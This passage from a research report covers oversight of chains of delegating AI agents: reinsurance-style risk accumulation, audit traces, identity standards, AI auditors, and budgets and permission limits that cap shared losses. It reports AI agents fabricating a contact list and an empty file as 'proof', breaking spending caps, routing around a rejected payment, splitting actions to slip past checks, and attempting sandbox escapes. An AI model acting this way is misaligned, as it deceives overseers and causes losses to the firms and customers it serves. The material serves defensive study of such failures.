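In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, a New York University study, Zhu (2026) proposes that insurers record which model providers, cloud services and software connectors their customers share, and consider these shared dependencies when setting limits on accumulated risk. Zhu also wants prices to depend on what an agent has permission to do, rather than mainly on the customer's revenue. This would avoid an error like the London market's use of premium income to measure exposure.

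Insurers have few past claims to guide these prices. Leung and colleagues mention a companion study that compared AI insurance products with 3,054 publicly recorded incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent cause of harm. Public records may miss quiet failures such as drift, but the mismatch suggests that insurers do not yet know which AI losses will be common.

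Firms can reduce their dependence on one provider by arranging a second, but Leung and colleagues stress that this backup must be real rather than nominal. The evidence on shared errors suggests this is difficult, because a second provider may keep a service running during an outage but still repeat the first provider's mistakes.

### Could AI reinsurance create a literal spiral?

As long as claims data are scarce, Zhu recommends that insurers buy quota-share reinsurance and excess-of-loss cover on their total AI losses. If insurers use more reinsurance, they could end up passing AI losses around among themselves, as the London market did with losses from storms and oil rigs.

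A shared model's failure would cause many original losses at the same time, but it could create a spiral only if insurers also reinsured each other.

Insurers might reinsure each other because their risks seem unrelated, as in Bain's example of European and Japanese reinsurers that exchange windstorm risk. Suppose one insurer covers hospitals, another covers retailers, and each reinsures the same amount of the other's losses. The exchange helps if only the hospitals or only the retailers suffer a loss, but it gives no protection if both use the same model and it causes them equal losses.

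This is still not a spiral, because neither insurer's own claim returns to it. For a claim to return, the contracts would have to cover reinsurance that the buyer has sold, as whole-account contracts did in London. Claims would circulate for many rounds only if the insurers also kept very little of each claim and bought little reinsurance outside the circle. The exposure would be hidden only if the contracts also concealed how much of each portfolio depended on the same provider.

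The last condition is already partly met. Silent AI exposure exists in cyber, professional liability and other policies, so a reinsurer that covers a whole portfolio may not know how many policyholders use the same model. Some companies also back several AI products. Leung and colleagues list Munich Re as involved in a performance guarantee, a small-business liability policy and a programme for Google Cloud customers, which is evidence of concentration but not of a circle.

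Neither Leung and colleagues nor Zhu describes a case of AI losses returning to an insurer through reinsurance. Dedicated AI cover is also new, and Leung and colleagues list policy limits of only $25 million for Armilla and $50 million for its competitor AIUC. A large spiral is therefore more likely to start in broad cyber or liability reinsurance, where AI is one cause of loss among many, than in these specialist policies.

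The type of reinsurance contract will affect the risk. Cyber reinsurance still relies heavily on quota-share contracts, but Zhu reports that insurers are using more excess-of-loss cover as the cyber market develops, and expects the same in AI insurance. AI insurance would then make more use of the kind of contract that made losses in the LMX spiral so hard to predict.

Catastrophe bonds pay an insurer when a specified event occurs. They could counter a spiral by moving losses to investors outside the insurance market, which would raise the leakage factor. Leung and colleagues found that none existed for AI failures, because the market has not agreed on what event should trigger payment. A provider's outage is easy to observe but may have little relation to insured losses, since a subtle error in a model could cause large losses without any outage.

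## Who can see a whole chain of delegation?

A company cannot add up exposure that appears only in other companies' records. To see a whole chain of agents, someone must collect those records, join them and interpret the result. How well anyone can do this depends on what each agent records, who governs the agents, and which technical standards exist. Some of the most important standards were still drafts in late 2026.

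### What a trace must contain

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four kinds of record. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

- An interaction record contains what a user asked for or approved, and the messages between agents.
- A delegation record names the agent that passed on authority and the agent that received it, and states what the authority covers and when it expires.
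- An authorisation transition record shows a change in permission, such as a new approval or a cancellation.
- An action record shows what an agent did, on whose behalf and with what permission.

Each record also includes a trace identifier, which is a code shared by the whole job, and a reference to the event that led to it. An auditor can use these to put records from different systems in order.

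Changes in permission need their own records because an agent may rely on an outdated permission. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the trace showed only the original permission, the purchase would look authorised.

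A trace should also show where information came from. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who made the file and from what evidence would have distinguished it from a real list.

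The sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft have no field for how much of a shared limit an action uses up. Five payments that each agent had permission to make could therefore look proper in all four kinds of record. To reveal an accumulation, an action record would also need the amount and the limit it counts towards.

### One complaint in three logs

For example, the two wrong charges in the complaint cost £150 in total, although the shop wanted a person to review anything over £100. If each of the three agents keeps only its own log, the logs might contain the following.

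| Fact | Service agent's log | Billing agent's log | Sub-agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The customer | The shop's service agent | The billing agent |
| On whose authority | The shop's | The payments company's | Not recorded |
| Permission used | To pay refunds and send vouchers | To credit accounts | To read subscription histories |
| Action | Gave the customer £90 and passed on the case | Credited £60 | Found a £60 charge |
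| Counted towards the £100 limit | £90 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

All three logs are accurate, but none contains the total.

The logs would also help little if the £60 went to the wrong account. The payments company has the service agent's request but not the customer's words, so it could not tell whether the customer or the service agent gave the wrong details. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar problem with a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without a joined trace, the traveller cannot show which of the three agents was at fault.

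### Who can monitor what

Reid and colleagues call their three governance settings tiers. The table summarises what each one means for monitoring.

| Tier | What an organisation can monitor | What it cannot see by itself | Who could monitor the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | Every agent | Whatever it failed to log | The organisation |
| Federated: several organisations share rules | Its own agents and their dealings with others | What happens inside other members' systems | A body acting under the shared rules |
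| Open: no common authority | Its own agents and their dealings with others | Often, who is responsible for the other agents | Nobody |

An organisation that governs every agent can still lose track of them. If ten agents share one login, the log may not show which agent used it or for whom. Reid and colleagues point out that even a complete record may not reveal a decisive mistake, because harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable. The compensation payments in the experiment by Ma and colleagues nearly fit this pattern.

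Under shared rules, each organisation could sign the records of its own agents' actions. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. If the payments company signed a record saying it had credited £60, it could not later change that record without others noticing, though the signature would not prove that it had credited the money. Reid and colleagues also suggest a shared log and monitoring that combines data from all members. The shop and the payments company could agree to this in their contract, but they would need to do so before a dispute arose.

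In open settings, nobody can require an agent to carry an identity. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts, but people who run their own agents have no such issuer. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that could establish only about 17,000 human principals for more than 1.5 million agents. An agent that behaves badly can also return under a new name. A trace might therefore list every agent in a chain without showing who was responsible for them.

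### When agents outpace their reviewers

Reid and colleagues treat scattered records and fast agents as separate risks, but solving the first can make the second worse, because people have more to read when the records are joined into one trace. If the shop handles 2,000 complaints a day and a person spends three minutes on each trace, the reading would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time reviewers.

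Overloaded reviewers tend to trust the system's output, approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This may go unnoticed until a serious mistake gets through. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can also let software approve minor actions that are easy to reverse, and test its reviewers by slipping known errors into the queue.

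Even one trace can be hard to follow, because the planning behind a decision may be spread across several agents. The reasoning a model writes out also does not always match what it acts on. Reid and colleagues propose asking reviewers to reconstruct finished jobs from the records, and measuring how long they take and how many hand-overs they miss. An organisation could use this test to check whether its traces are usable before it needs them.

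### How to link the records

The simplest link is the trace identifier, which each agent includes whenever it calls another agent or a tool. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, already lets ordinary software pass on such identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz want to extend it to carry the agents' identities, the chain of delegation and the permissions in force. If one agent fails to pass the identifier on, the auditor sees two traces that seem unrelated.

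Agents also need identities that are specific enough. Flanagan (2026) explains in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying a piece of software is different from identifying one running copy of it. If the payments company runs 500 copies of its billing agent, the software's name would not show which copy credited the wrong account. Even if a service knows exactly which agent is calling, it may have no reason to allow the request, because an agent's identity shows little about what it is authorized to do.

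An agent presents an access token with its request to show what it may do. Under OAuth, the standard that Drift's customers used, the token can also identify the earlier parties in the chain. A token that reached the payments company's database could list the customer, the service agent, the billing agent and the sub-agent in order. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let agents add names to this list but not remove or reorder them.

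A list of names does not show whether each agent passed on only authority that it had. According to the IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), the organisation that issues the tokens often enforces this limit only through its own policy. Another organisation that receives a token cannot tell from the token alone whether the agents kept to the limit. The payments company would have to trust the shop's word that its service agent had stayed within its authority.

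An agent's own account of its actions may be wrong, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want tools and services to keep separate records of the requests they receive. The payment system would record the £60 credit whatever the billing agent reported. Important records would also go into a log that allows additions but no changes. These measures would not help if a service refused to record what happened, or if all the operators colluded. The design is meant for investigations after the event and does not cover using traces to stop an action in progress.

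### The standards in late 2026

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. The paper lists repeated delegation between agents and trust between separate organisations among the problems still to come. The foundation's discussion group on AI identity leaves writing protocols to working groups, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* page.

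One of those groups, AuthZEN, adopted two official drafts in June 2026 (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers actions that must wait for an approval or some other condition. The other covers permission to use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Both could help show why a system allowed an action, but neither is a finished standard.

The IETF is working on several of the other parts. Its OAuth group's new charter, from June 2026, explicitly includes agents acting for users. The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) counts several dozen drafts by individuals on agent identity or delegation, but finds no standard for an audit trail that organisations can exchange and nobody can alter. Anyone may submit such a draft, so the number indicates interest rather than agreement.

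Some of the proposals rely on existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how to apply them to agents without inventing new protocols. Kasselman, Lombardo and their colleagues work at firms including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, which may make adoption more likely. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) combines OAuth extensions to record a user's consent and handle delegation over several steps. Another IETF group, WIMSE, works on identities for running software. According to IETF minutes from July 2026, its draft on identity credentials had reached the group's final round of comments, and the draft's editors hoped to finish before the November meeting.

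Work on joining the records is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Kühlewind, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group on the problem. Kühlewind argued that existing logs, tracing systems and permission systems each capture part of what happens but offer no common way to connect it across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to its own record, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The session is progress, but it is still several steps from a standard that companies can use.

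In open settings, the formats for digital identities are more developed than the institutions behind them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents one open framework. Reid and colleagues think the main gap is the lack of a widely trusted issuer. They compare this with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made certificates almost universal, but nobody has the funding or the standing to do the same for agents.

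With so many organisations involved, the standards could be incompatible. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between W3C and IETF than readers might expect. Reid and colleagues are more concerned that companies selling agents may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently. The shop and the payments company could then each keep good traces but be unable to join them.

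### An agent as auditor

If people cannot read every trace, another agent might do it. Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 recorded runs of their simulated workflows. In 44 of the runs, the agents had produced the failure that the workflow was designed to expose. The auditing agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, received the messages, tool calls and results, along with the company's policies and permissions, with any labels that would have given away the answer removed.

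The auditor had to identify where the agents' work met, how the problem developed from there, which rule it broke and which recorded steps proved it. It found all 44 planted failures, and the citations in 80 of its 81 findings led to real steps in the record. When the same model was simply asked to audit the runs, it reported a problem in 43 of the 44, but only 42 of its 87 findings had citations that could be traced to real steps. The stricter format made the findings much easier to check but hardly changed how often the model reported a problem. A citation to a real step may still fail to support the finding, so that needs a separate check.

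The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a planted failure. The agents could have made other mistakes in these runs, so the reports aren't necessarily false alarms. Ma and colleagues examined 30 unexpected findings from a separate test of repaired workflows, and classed 14 as related risks between agents, 14 as ordinary operational failures and 2 as unproven leads. This suggests that many of the 33 reports may be of real problems, but it doesn't show how many.

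The auditor flagged all 44 planted failures, but it reported a problem in 77 of the 100 runs, and an auditor that did so in every run would also have flagged all 44. The result is stronger evidence because, in a related test on the same runs, a blind review confirmed that the auditor's reports had identified all 44. Even so, the reports could overwhelm the people who have to act on them. Suppose a company audits 1,000 runs and 10 of them contain a particular serious failure. If the auditor also reports problems in 59 per cent of the others, as it did in the test, people would have to sort through reports on about 590 runs to find those 10. A real workflow might produce fewer reports, since Ma and colleagues designed theirs to go wrong.

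The choice of model made a large difference. With the same strict format, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a problem in all 44 runs with planted failures and Kimi K2.6 in 41, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning in only 18. A company would need to test its auditor on known failures before relying on it.

The auditor also had the record of the whole workflow, which neither the shop nor the payments company would have. It even received documents that the working agents had never opened. The test shows that an agent can find failures in a complete trace, but getting a complete trace is the harder problem when a chain crosses several companies.

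### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A complete trace can reveal a lot about the person at the start of the chain. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. The airline doesn't need to know those reasons to sell a ticket. If every service receives the same trace identifier, companies could also combine their records to build a picture of the user's life.

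Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections. The shared log could hold only a hash of each record, a short code calculated from its contents that makes later changes detectable without revealing the record itself. Systems could encrypt trace identifiers so that only an auditor can read them, or use a different identifier for each service. But an identifier that stops companies from tracking a customer also stops them from joining their own records. The log would still reveal that an interaction took place and when.

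A trace could also reveal company secrets, by showing the shop how many agents the payments company uses, how it organises them and which suppliers it depends on. One solution is to replace that part of the trace with a code that outsiders cannot interpret. The shop would no longer see the sub-agent, but an independent auditor with access to both companies' records could. Organisations can also share results without sharing all the data behind them. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by exchanging patterns rather than customer records.

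Detailed traces also cost money to store and read. In tests by Ma and colleagues, giving the auditor a map of the connections between agents cut its input tokens by about 22 per cent, and it still found all 44 planted failures. That makes auditing cheaper, but paying people to investigate the findings may be the larger expense. A company could reduce both costs by keeping full traces only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

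### Records that nobody adds up

A company can also keep all these records and still miss the total, as the compensation test showed. Someone therefore has to be responsible for each shared limit and be told every amount that counts towards it.

Adding up the logs can count the same payment twice. If the billing agent reports its £60 credit back to the shop, the credit may appear in both companies' logs, and a plain sum would give £210 instead of £150. Gross claims in the reinsurance spiral were inflated in much the same way. The sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft give each event its own identifier, which could prevent double counting if both companies used the same identifier for the same payment.

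Working out the total requires much less information than a full investigation. The payments company could send the shop only the trace identifier, the payment's identifier and the amount, and keep the subscription history and the sub-agent's work to itself. The shop could then see that the complaint had cost £150, and would need the rest of the trace only if it wanted to know why.

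## How can the total exposure of a chain be capped?

The shop can see from joined records that a complaint has cost £150, but only after the money has gone. To cap the total, it needs a control that acts before each payment and counts what other agents have already paid. Better models would not remove this need. Fortune (2026) reports that a team called T54 believes safer models make failures rarer but cannot eliminate them. The team argues that without a way to cap losses, people will sensibly give agents only low-risk tasks.

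### Choosing what to count

Money is the simplest thing to cap, because a payment system can add up payments and check them against a limit. A spending cap works less well for harms that have no obvious price. A company could count the confidential records its agents disclose, but even one disclosure may be unacceptable, as with the sealed bid in the tests by Ma and colleagues. It could count irreversible actions, but then a £1 refund and a deleted database would each count as one. It could cap the probability of harm, which puts very different actions on one scale, but somebody has to estimate that probability.

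*Bounded Agents* uses a budget with six ceilings, which cover the depth of delegation, the total damage the chain could do, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the combining of access to different domains, and computing cost. The software around the agents sets these ceilings when a session starts and keeps count. Agents cannot renegotiate the ceilings, which can be lowered but not raised along the chain.

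*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes one running balance of risk for a whole fleet of agents. The balance is measured in value at risk, a level of loss that has only a small, chosen chance of being exceeded, after allowing for whatever the owner could undo. In a controlled study, separate checks approved every purchase, yet the fleet overdrew its risk limit by a factor of 2.4 on average, and by a factor of 48 with a thousand agents. Because an agent could also misdescribe an action, or split it into parts small enough to pass, the software that runs the agents has to classify the actions and add up their risk.

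### A spending limit that agents share

Giving each sub-agent a budget no larger than its parent's does not cap the total if several can receive the same £100. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, therefore add the condition

b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where B is the parent's remaining budget, b₀ is what it keeps, and b₁ to bₙ are the amounts it reserves for its n sub-agents. If every sub-agent follows the same rule, the whole tree can never spend more than the original £100. The system must make each reservation in one indivisible step, or two sub-agents that start at the same moment could claim the same money.

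Agents can also draw on a single shared budget. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a test in which four sub-agents ran at once under a shared limit of $0.05. They spent $0.04 in total. Requests were filled in the order they arrived, so one sub-agent made 11 calls and another only 2. A shared budget can therefore keep total spending under the limit but leave too little for the most important job.

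Both arrangements can fail when messages are lost. Suppose the billing agent credits £60 but its reply never reaches the shop. If the shop's software treats the payment as failed, puts £60 back in the budget and tries again, the customer receives £120 but only £60 is deducted from the budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that, before an agent acts, the system set aside the most the action could cost and issue a signed permit for that one operation. The payment gateway checks the permit before accepting the request and uses a code in the permit to recognise repeated messages. Spending stayed within the budget despite crashes, retries, broken connections and payments that completed late. The drawback is that money can sit idle while the outcome of a payment is uncertain.

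### A budget for the chance of harm

Wang applies the same accounting to probability. The agent at the root of the tree starts with a risk budget δ, the largest acceptable chance that the tree causes a specified harm. Agents may divide this budget among their sub-agents but cannot copy it. An agent draws on the budget only when it requests an action or a permission that could cause the harm, so starting a sandboxed sub-agent uses none of it.

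A gate outside the agents first checks each request against fixed rules, such as a ban on certain destinations. It then obtains an upper bound, aᵢ, on the chance that request i will cause harm. If the remaining budget covers aᵢ, the gate, in a single step, deducts aᵢ and authorises one action with its details fixed. Otherwise it refuses or asks for a narrower request. The deduction applies even to requests that a person has approved, and it stands even if the action proves harmless.

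In an invented example, a coding agent has to repair a live service with a risk budget of 1 per cent.

| Request | Upper bound on chance of harm | Decision | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 20 sandboxed sub-agents | No charge | Approved | 1.00% |
| Read a secret key | 0.20% | Approved | 0.80% |
| Deploy the patch to a few customers | 0.30% | Approved | 0.50% |
| Repeat that deployment after an error | 0.30% | Approved | 0.20% |
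| Deploy the patch to all customers | 0.40% | Refused | 0.20% |
| Deploy it to a tenth of customers | 0.15% | Approved | 0.05% |

The gate would have approved the full deployment at the start, when the budget could cover it, but it blocks the same request later because other requests have already used part of the budget.

Wang proves that this procedure keeps the chance of harm within the budget. Let Hᵢ be the event that approved request i causes harm. If P(Hᵢ | everything known before approval) ≤ aᵢ for every request, and the charges aᵢ never add up to more than δ, then the chance that at least one request in the tree causes harm is at most δ.

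The proof is short. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Each separate chance, P(Hᵢ), is the average of the conditional chance over everything that might have happened before approval, so it cannot exceed the average charge, E[aᵢ]. Therefore

P(H₁ or H₂ or …) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … ≤ E[a₁ + a₂ + …] ≤ δ.

None of these steps requires agents to fail independently or the tree to stop at a certain depth. The guarantee holds even where authority would otherwise keep multiplying, because the gate refuses requests once the budget runs out. It also covers shared defects if each charge allows for them, though the charges can then add up to much more than the actual risk. If the gate approves five requests before any results are known, and one defect with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring would make all five harmful, the charges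 total at least 0.5 per cent, even though the defect adds only about 0.1 per cent to the chance of harm.

Deducting from the budget for actions rather than for new sub-agents lets a parent agent compare more candidates. Wang simulated a parent that picks the best-looking of several sandboxed candidates, with a budget of 5 per cent and a deduction of 1 per cent. Deducting for every candidate limited the parent to five. When only the chosen candidate counted, the parent did best comparing 14, and the average value of the result rose by about 6 per cent.

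The guarantee covers one tree at a time. If the shop gives each of its 2,000 daily complaints a budget of 1 per cent, it could have an average of up to 20 harmful cases a day. To keep the chance of any harm in a day to 1 per cent, the shop would have to treat the day's work as one tree, which leaves an average of 0.0005 per cent for each complaint. The budget also does not limit how much damage a harmful action does.

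### Can anyone set the charges correctly?

The theorem takes the charges as given, but setting them is the hard part. Each charge must be a true upper bound for the request that the parent actually chose. Neither an average over all branches nor a monitor's score guarantees this.

Testing can support a charge, but only with many trials. If an action causes no harm in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its chance of harm at 3/n. A charge of 0.2 per cent would need about 1,500 trials without harm, on requests representative of real work, and a charge of 0.0005 per cent would need about 600,000. Wang suggests statistical methods as starting points but warns that changing conditions or a deliberate attack could invalidate them.

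A company can avoid some of this work by making a harm impossible. If the refund tool cannot pay more than £20, nobody needs to estimate the chance that it pays £5,000. So it makes sense to cap ordinary spending and keep the probability budget for a few severe harms that no simple limit can rule out.

### Budgets of expected loss

*Delegation Risk*, an online framework, sets a budget for expected loss, which it calculates by multiplying the chance of each harm by its cost and adding up the results. Its example is a research assistant with three components: a summariser with an expected loss of $150, an agent that deploys code with $1,100, and a coordinator with $520. The total of $1,770 is within the budget of $2,000 a month.

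Adding expected losses is correct even when the harms are related, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. But the total expected loss does not limit what a bad month could cost. In the example, buggy code has a 5 per cent chance of costing $20,000, so it uses $1,000 of the budget. Malicious code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $1 million, so it uses only $100. If all six harms happened together, they would cost $1,177,000.

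An expected loss of $1,770 implies that the chance of losing $1 million or more is below 0.2 per cent, but it doesn't show whether losses will arrive together. The shop's mistaken refunds, which average £800 a day, would fit within a budget of £1,000 a day whether they came steadily or on rare days that cost £80,000 each. *The Irreversibility Budget* identifies this as the main problem still to solve, since one trigger can cause many losses that a simple sum treats as separate.

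The arithmetic can also go wrong in simpler ways. *Delegation Risk* adds a check that catches 99 per cent of malicious deployments and gives the new total as $671. The check reduces the risk by only $99, so the total should be $1,671. The paper's figure leaves out the $1,000 risk from buggy code.

### Permissions that can only narrow

A budget limits how much agents can do, while narrower permissions limit which actions they can take. Under the rules of Tripathi and colleagues, a sub-agent can use only the tools and data that both it and its caller are allowed to use. It works at the stricter of their two security levels, and if either agent needs a person's approval for an action, both do.

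Tripathi and colleagues tested these rules on 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke a policy. They compared the results with those of a system that checked only users' roles and lists of permitted tools. Here, stopping an action includes holding it for approval or redirecting the agent.

| Measure | Roles and tool lists | Narrowing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped | 2.1% | 4.2% |
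| Hand-overs that lowered the security level | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time for each check | 38 milliseconds | 71 milliseconds |

The delay is trivial for most work, but the lost tasks are a real drawback. The 44 unsafe actions that got through mostly involved wrong or missing information, such as a document with the wrong label. The rules did worst against attempts to escape a sandbox or reach a network, letting through 9 of 43. This matters for Wang's risk budget, which deducts nothing for sandboxed work. Tripathi and colleagues designed both the system and the tests, so an independent test might find more gaps.

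Strict narrowing can also defeat the purpose of delegating. The shop's service agent has no tool for crediting subscription accounts. If the billing agent could use only the tools that both agents have, it could not make the £60 credit either.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) starts from the user's original grant, which states the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further hand-overs may follow. Each hand-over can narrow any of these but cannot add to them, and cancelling a permission also cancels those derived from it. The service agent could then pass on permission for one £60 credit without having a tool to issue the credit itself. *DelegateGuard* also proves that narrowing permissions cannot stop every attack unless the system controls content too. For instance, an agent allowed to email a customer could put another customer's details in the message.

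### Two repairs and their retests

Ma and colleagues tested two repairs: a shared spending limit and a way of passing on the requester's permissions. An AI agent wrote each repair, another reviewed it, and the team then ran the repaired workflow 20 times.

In the compensation test, the repair moved the check to the point of payment. The system added up everything the customer had received that quarter, from any agent, and refused any credit that would take the total above $40. Agents broke the cap in 10 of the 20 runs examined before the repair and in none of the 20 new runs after it.

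For the disclosure test, the repair required each request from the assistant to the specialist to include the question, the name of the employee asking, the person or project concerned and the fields that the employee could see. Trusted software supplied everything except the question. No restricted information reached the employee in 20 runs, and the answers passed a keyword check for relevance every time. In one run, the system rejected three requests to the finance specialist because they lacked the required details. The assistant then used the public directory and reported that the budget allocation was pending.

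Ma and colleagues picked ten runs with a breach and ten without, so the figure of 10 in 20 is not a failure rate. They retested the repairs with only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the least likely to break the cap in the main test. With 20 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16 per cent.

This uncertainty matters less for the payment limit, because the software blocks any payment over the limit whatever the model does. In the disclosure test, the specialist still read the full record and chose what to include in its answer, so another model might leak more.

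The repaired system had other problems. An auditing agent reported issues in 9 of the 20 new compensation runs. Sometimes the finance agent rejected a payment and another agent then made it under its own $20 limit, which kept the total within the cap but bypassed the rejection. A repair to the discount workflow was less successful, and 3 of 20 customers still received an email that misstated the decision. A gate can enforce a running total much more easily than the accuracy of a message, and the agents had no single up-to-date record of the decision to check against.

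### Limits on depth and loops

*Overlaying Governance* describes a form of delegation in which authority can pass through only a fixed number of hand-overs, K. Other forms make authority expire at a set time or require several people to approve it. A depth limit alone still lets each agent delegate to many others. The 156 agents in the earlier example could pay out £15,600 if each had its own permission to spend £100, but only £100 in total if they shared one £100 budget. Because a shared budget already caps total spending, a company that uses one needs depth limits mainly to control computing costs and keep traces short enough to follow.

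A shared budget can also end a loop. If the shop gives £10 each time a complaint comes back and caps the total for each complaint at £100, the payments stop after ten rounds. Both companies have to keep the same identifier on the complaint, or each return would start a new budget. Tripathi and colleagues leave circular interaction among agents for future work. Wang points out that sandboxed agents still need separate limits on how much computing they use.

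Any hard limit may stop a job halfway. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, 18 of 44 runs used up their budget without leaving any lasting output. When a rule made agents save a draft or checkpoint before the budget ran out, that number fell to 0 of 44. The researchers did not fully test whether the saved work was usable.

### Checks that agents make themselves

Some problems are hard to express as a number that a gate can check, such as a refund that stays within every limit but does not answer the customer's complaint. Tomašev and colleagues want each party to verify the work it receives. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and passes signed evidence of it to A. A then checks B's own work and confirms that B has checked C's.

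Agents that skip these steps would be faster and cheaper, which would give them an advantage in a competitive market. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose compulsory minimum checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data. To avoid overloading human reviewers, they want agents to interrupt people mainly when a task is important or unusually uncertain.

Few agents in the compensation test looked up the policy before breaking the cap, which gives little reason to rely on voluntary checks for anything that software can enforce.

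### Liability firebreaks

When a loss gets through, the companies along the chain have to settle who pays. Normally A would claim from B, and B would claim from C. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along the chain, without passing it on, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, the agents' operators would have to accept the liability.

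Suppose the billing agent wants to use an outside supplier. At a firebreak, the payments company would either promise to cover the shop's losses from the supplier's mistakes or send the case back to a person at the shop. The promise would make it clear who pays, as long as no other clause let the payments company recover the money from the shop.

But a guarantee does not make the loss smaller, and it is worth only what the guarantor can pay. A small company could guarantee thousands of chains and fail if many of them went wrong at once. It would need a limit on its total guarantees, counted before any recoveries, much like Lloyd's limit on gross losses. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that whoever takes on a task should deposit money before starting, which would make some of the promised money available but tie up capital.

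Stopping to ask a person has its own risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation puts a person in the chain to take the blame without giving them real control over the outcome.

### Who could enforce the limits between companies

The shop cannot inspect or reprogram the payments company's agents, so the best place to enforce a limit is usually the system that carries out the action. A payment system or database can refuse a request no matter how many agents have passed it along.

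| Control | Failure it stops | Main cost | Who could enforce it between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared spending limit | Small payments that add up to a large one | Some valid payments wait or fail | A payment system that both companies use, or one that checks a shared balance |
| Risk budget | Too many agents receiving dangerous authority | Reliable upper bounds need extensive testing | An independent gate that both companies trust |
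| Expected-loss budget | Average losses above what the company planned for | Estimates of probability and damage | Each company for its own agents, or an insurer that covers both |
| Narrowing permissions | A sub-agent gaining authority that nobody meant to give | Fewer completed tasks | The service that receives the request, if it can verify the permission |
| Depth and loop limits | Trees or loops that keep growing | Unfinished work | Each company, using a count that travels with the job |
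| Agents' own checks | Requests that fit every limit but not their purpose | Time, computing and interruptions | The company that receives the work, by refusing it without evidence of checks |
| Liability firebreak | Losses with no clear owner | Higher prices or more interruptions | Courts or arbitrators, under the contract |

Most of these arrangements require the companies to agree before the work begins. A shop that deals with a customer's personal agent on the open internet has no such agreement. It can still limit what its own systems will pay or disclose, which caps its direct losses but not the harm the other agent does elsewhere.

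### A disaster scenario for a shared model

All these controls could work in each chain and still leave a company exposed to many chains failing at once. Insurers at Lloyd's prepare for this kind of loss by working out what a specified disaster would cost them. Companies that use agents could likewise work out what they would lose if a model shared by many chains failed.

Suppose a faulty update reaches the model behind both the shop's service agent and the payments company's billing agent. For six hours, both agents approve the largest payment they can on every complaint. The shop would work through the following steps.

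1. List every agent that depends on the model, including those of suppliers. The shop finds its service agent and the billing agent.
2. Calculate the most these agents could do before somebody stops them. At 2,000 complaints a day, the shop receives about 500 in six hours. With a limit of £100 each, the service agent could pay out £50,000. If 200 of the complaints also go to the billing agent, which has its own £100 limit, it could credit another £20,000.
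3. Record the gross loss of £70,000, and only then subtract recoveries. If the shop expects the payments company to bear £20,000 and an insurer to pay £40,000, its net loss is £10,000.
4. Ask whether the same event could stop those recoveries. The insurer may face claims from thousands of other customers who use the model, and the payments company may have its own losses to pay.

The shop could then judge whether it could survive the gross loss of £70,000. If not, it could add a limit of £5,000 an hour on all payments for its complaints, including the billing agent's credits. That would leave room for ordinary refunds and reduce its maximum loss in the scenario to £30,000.

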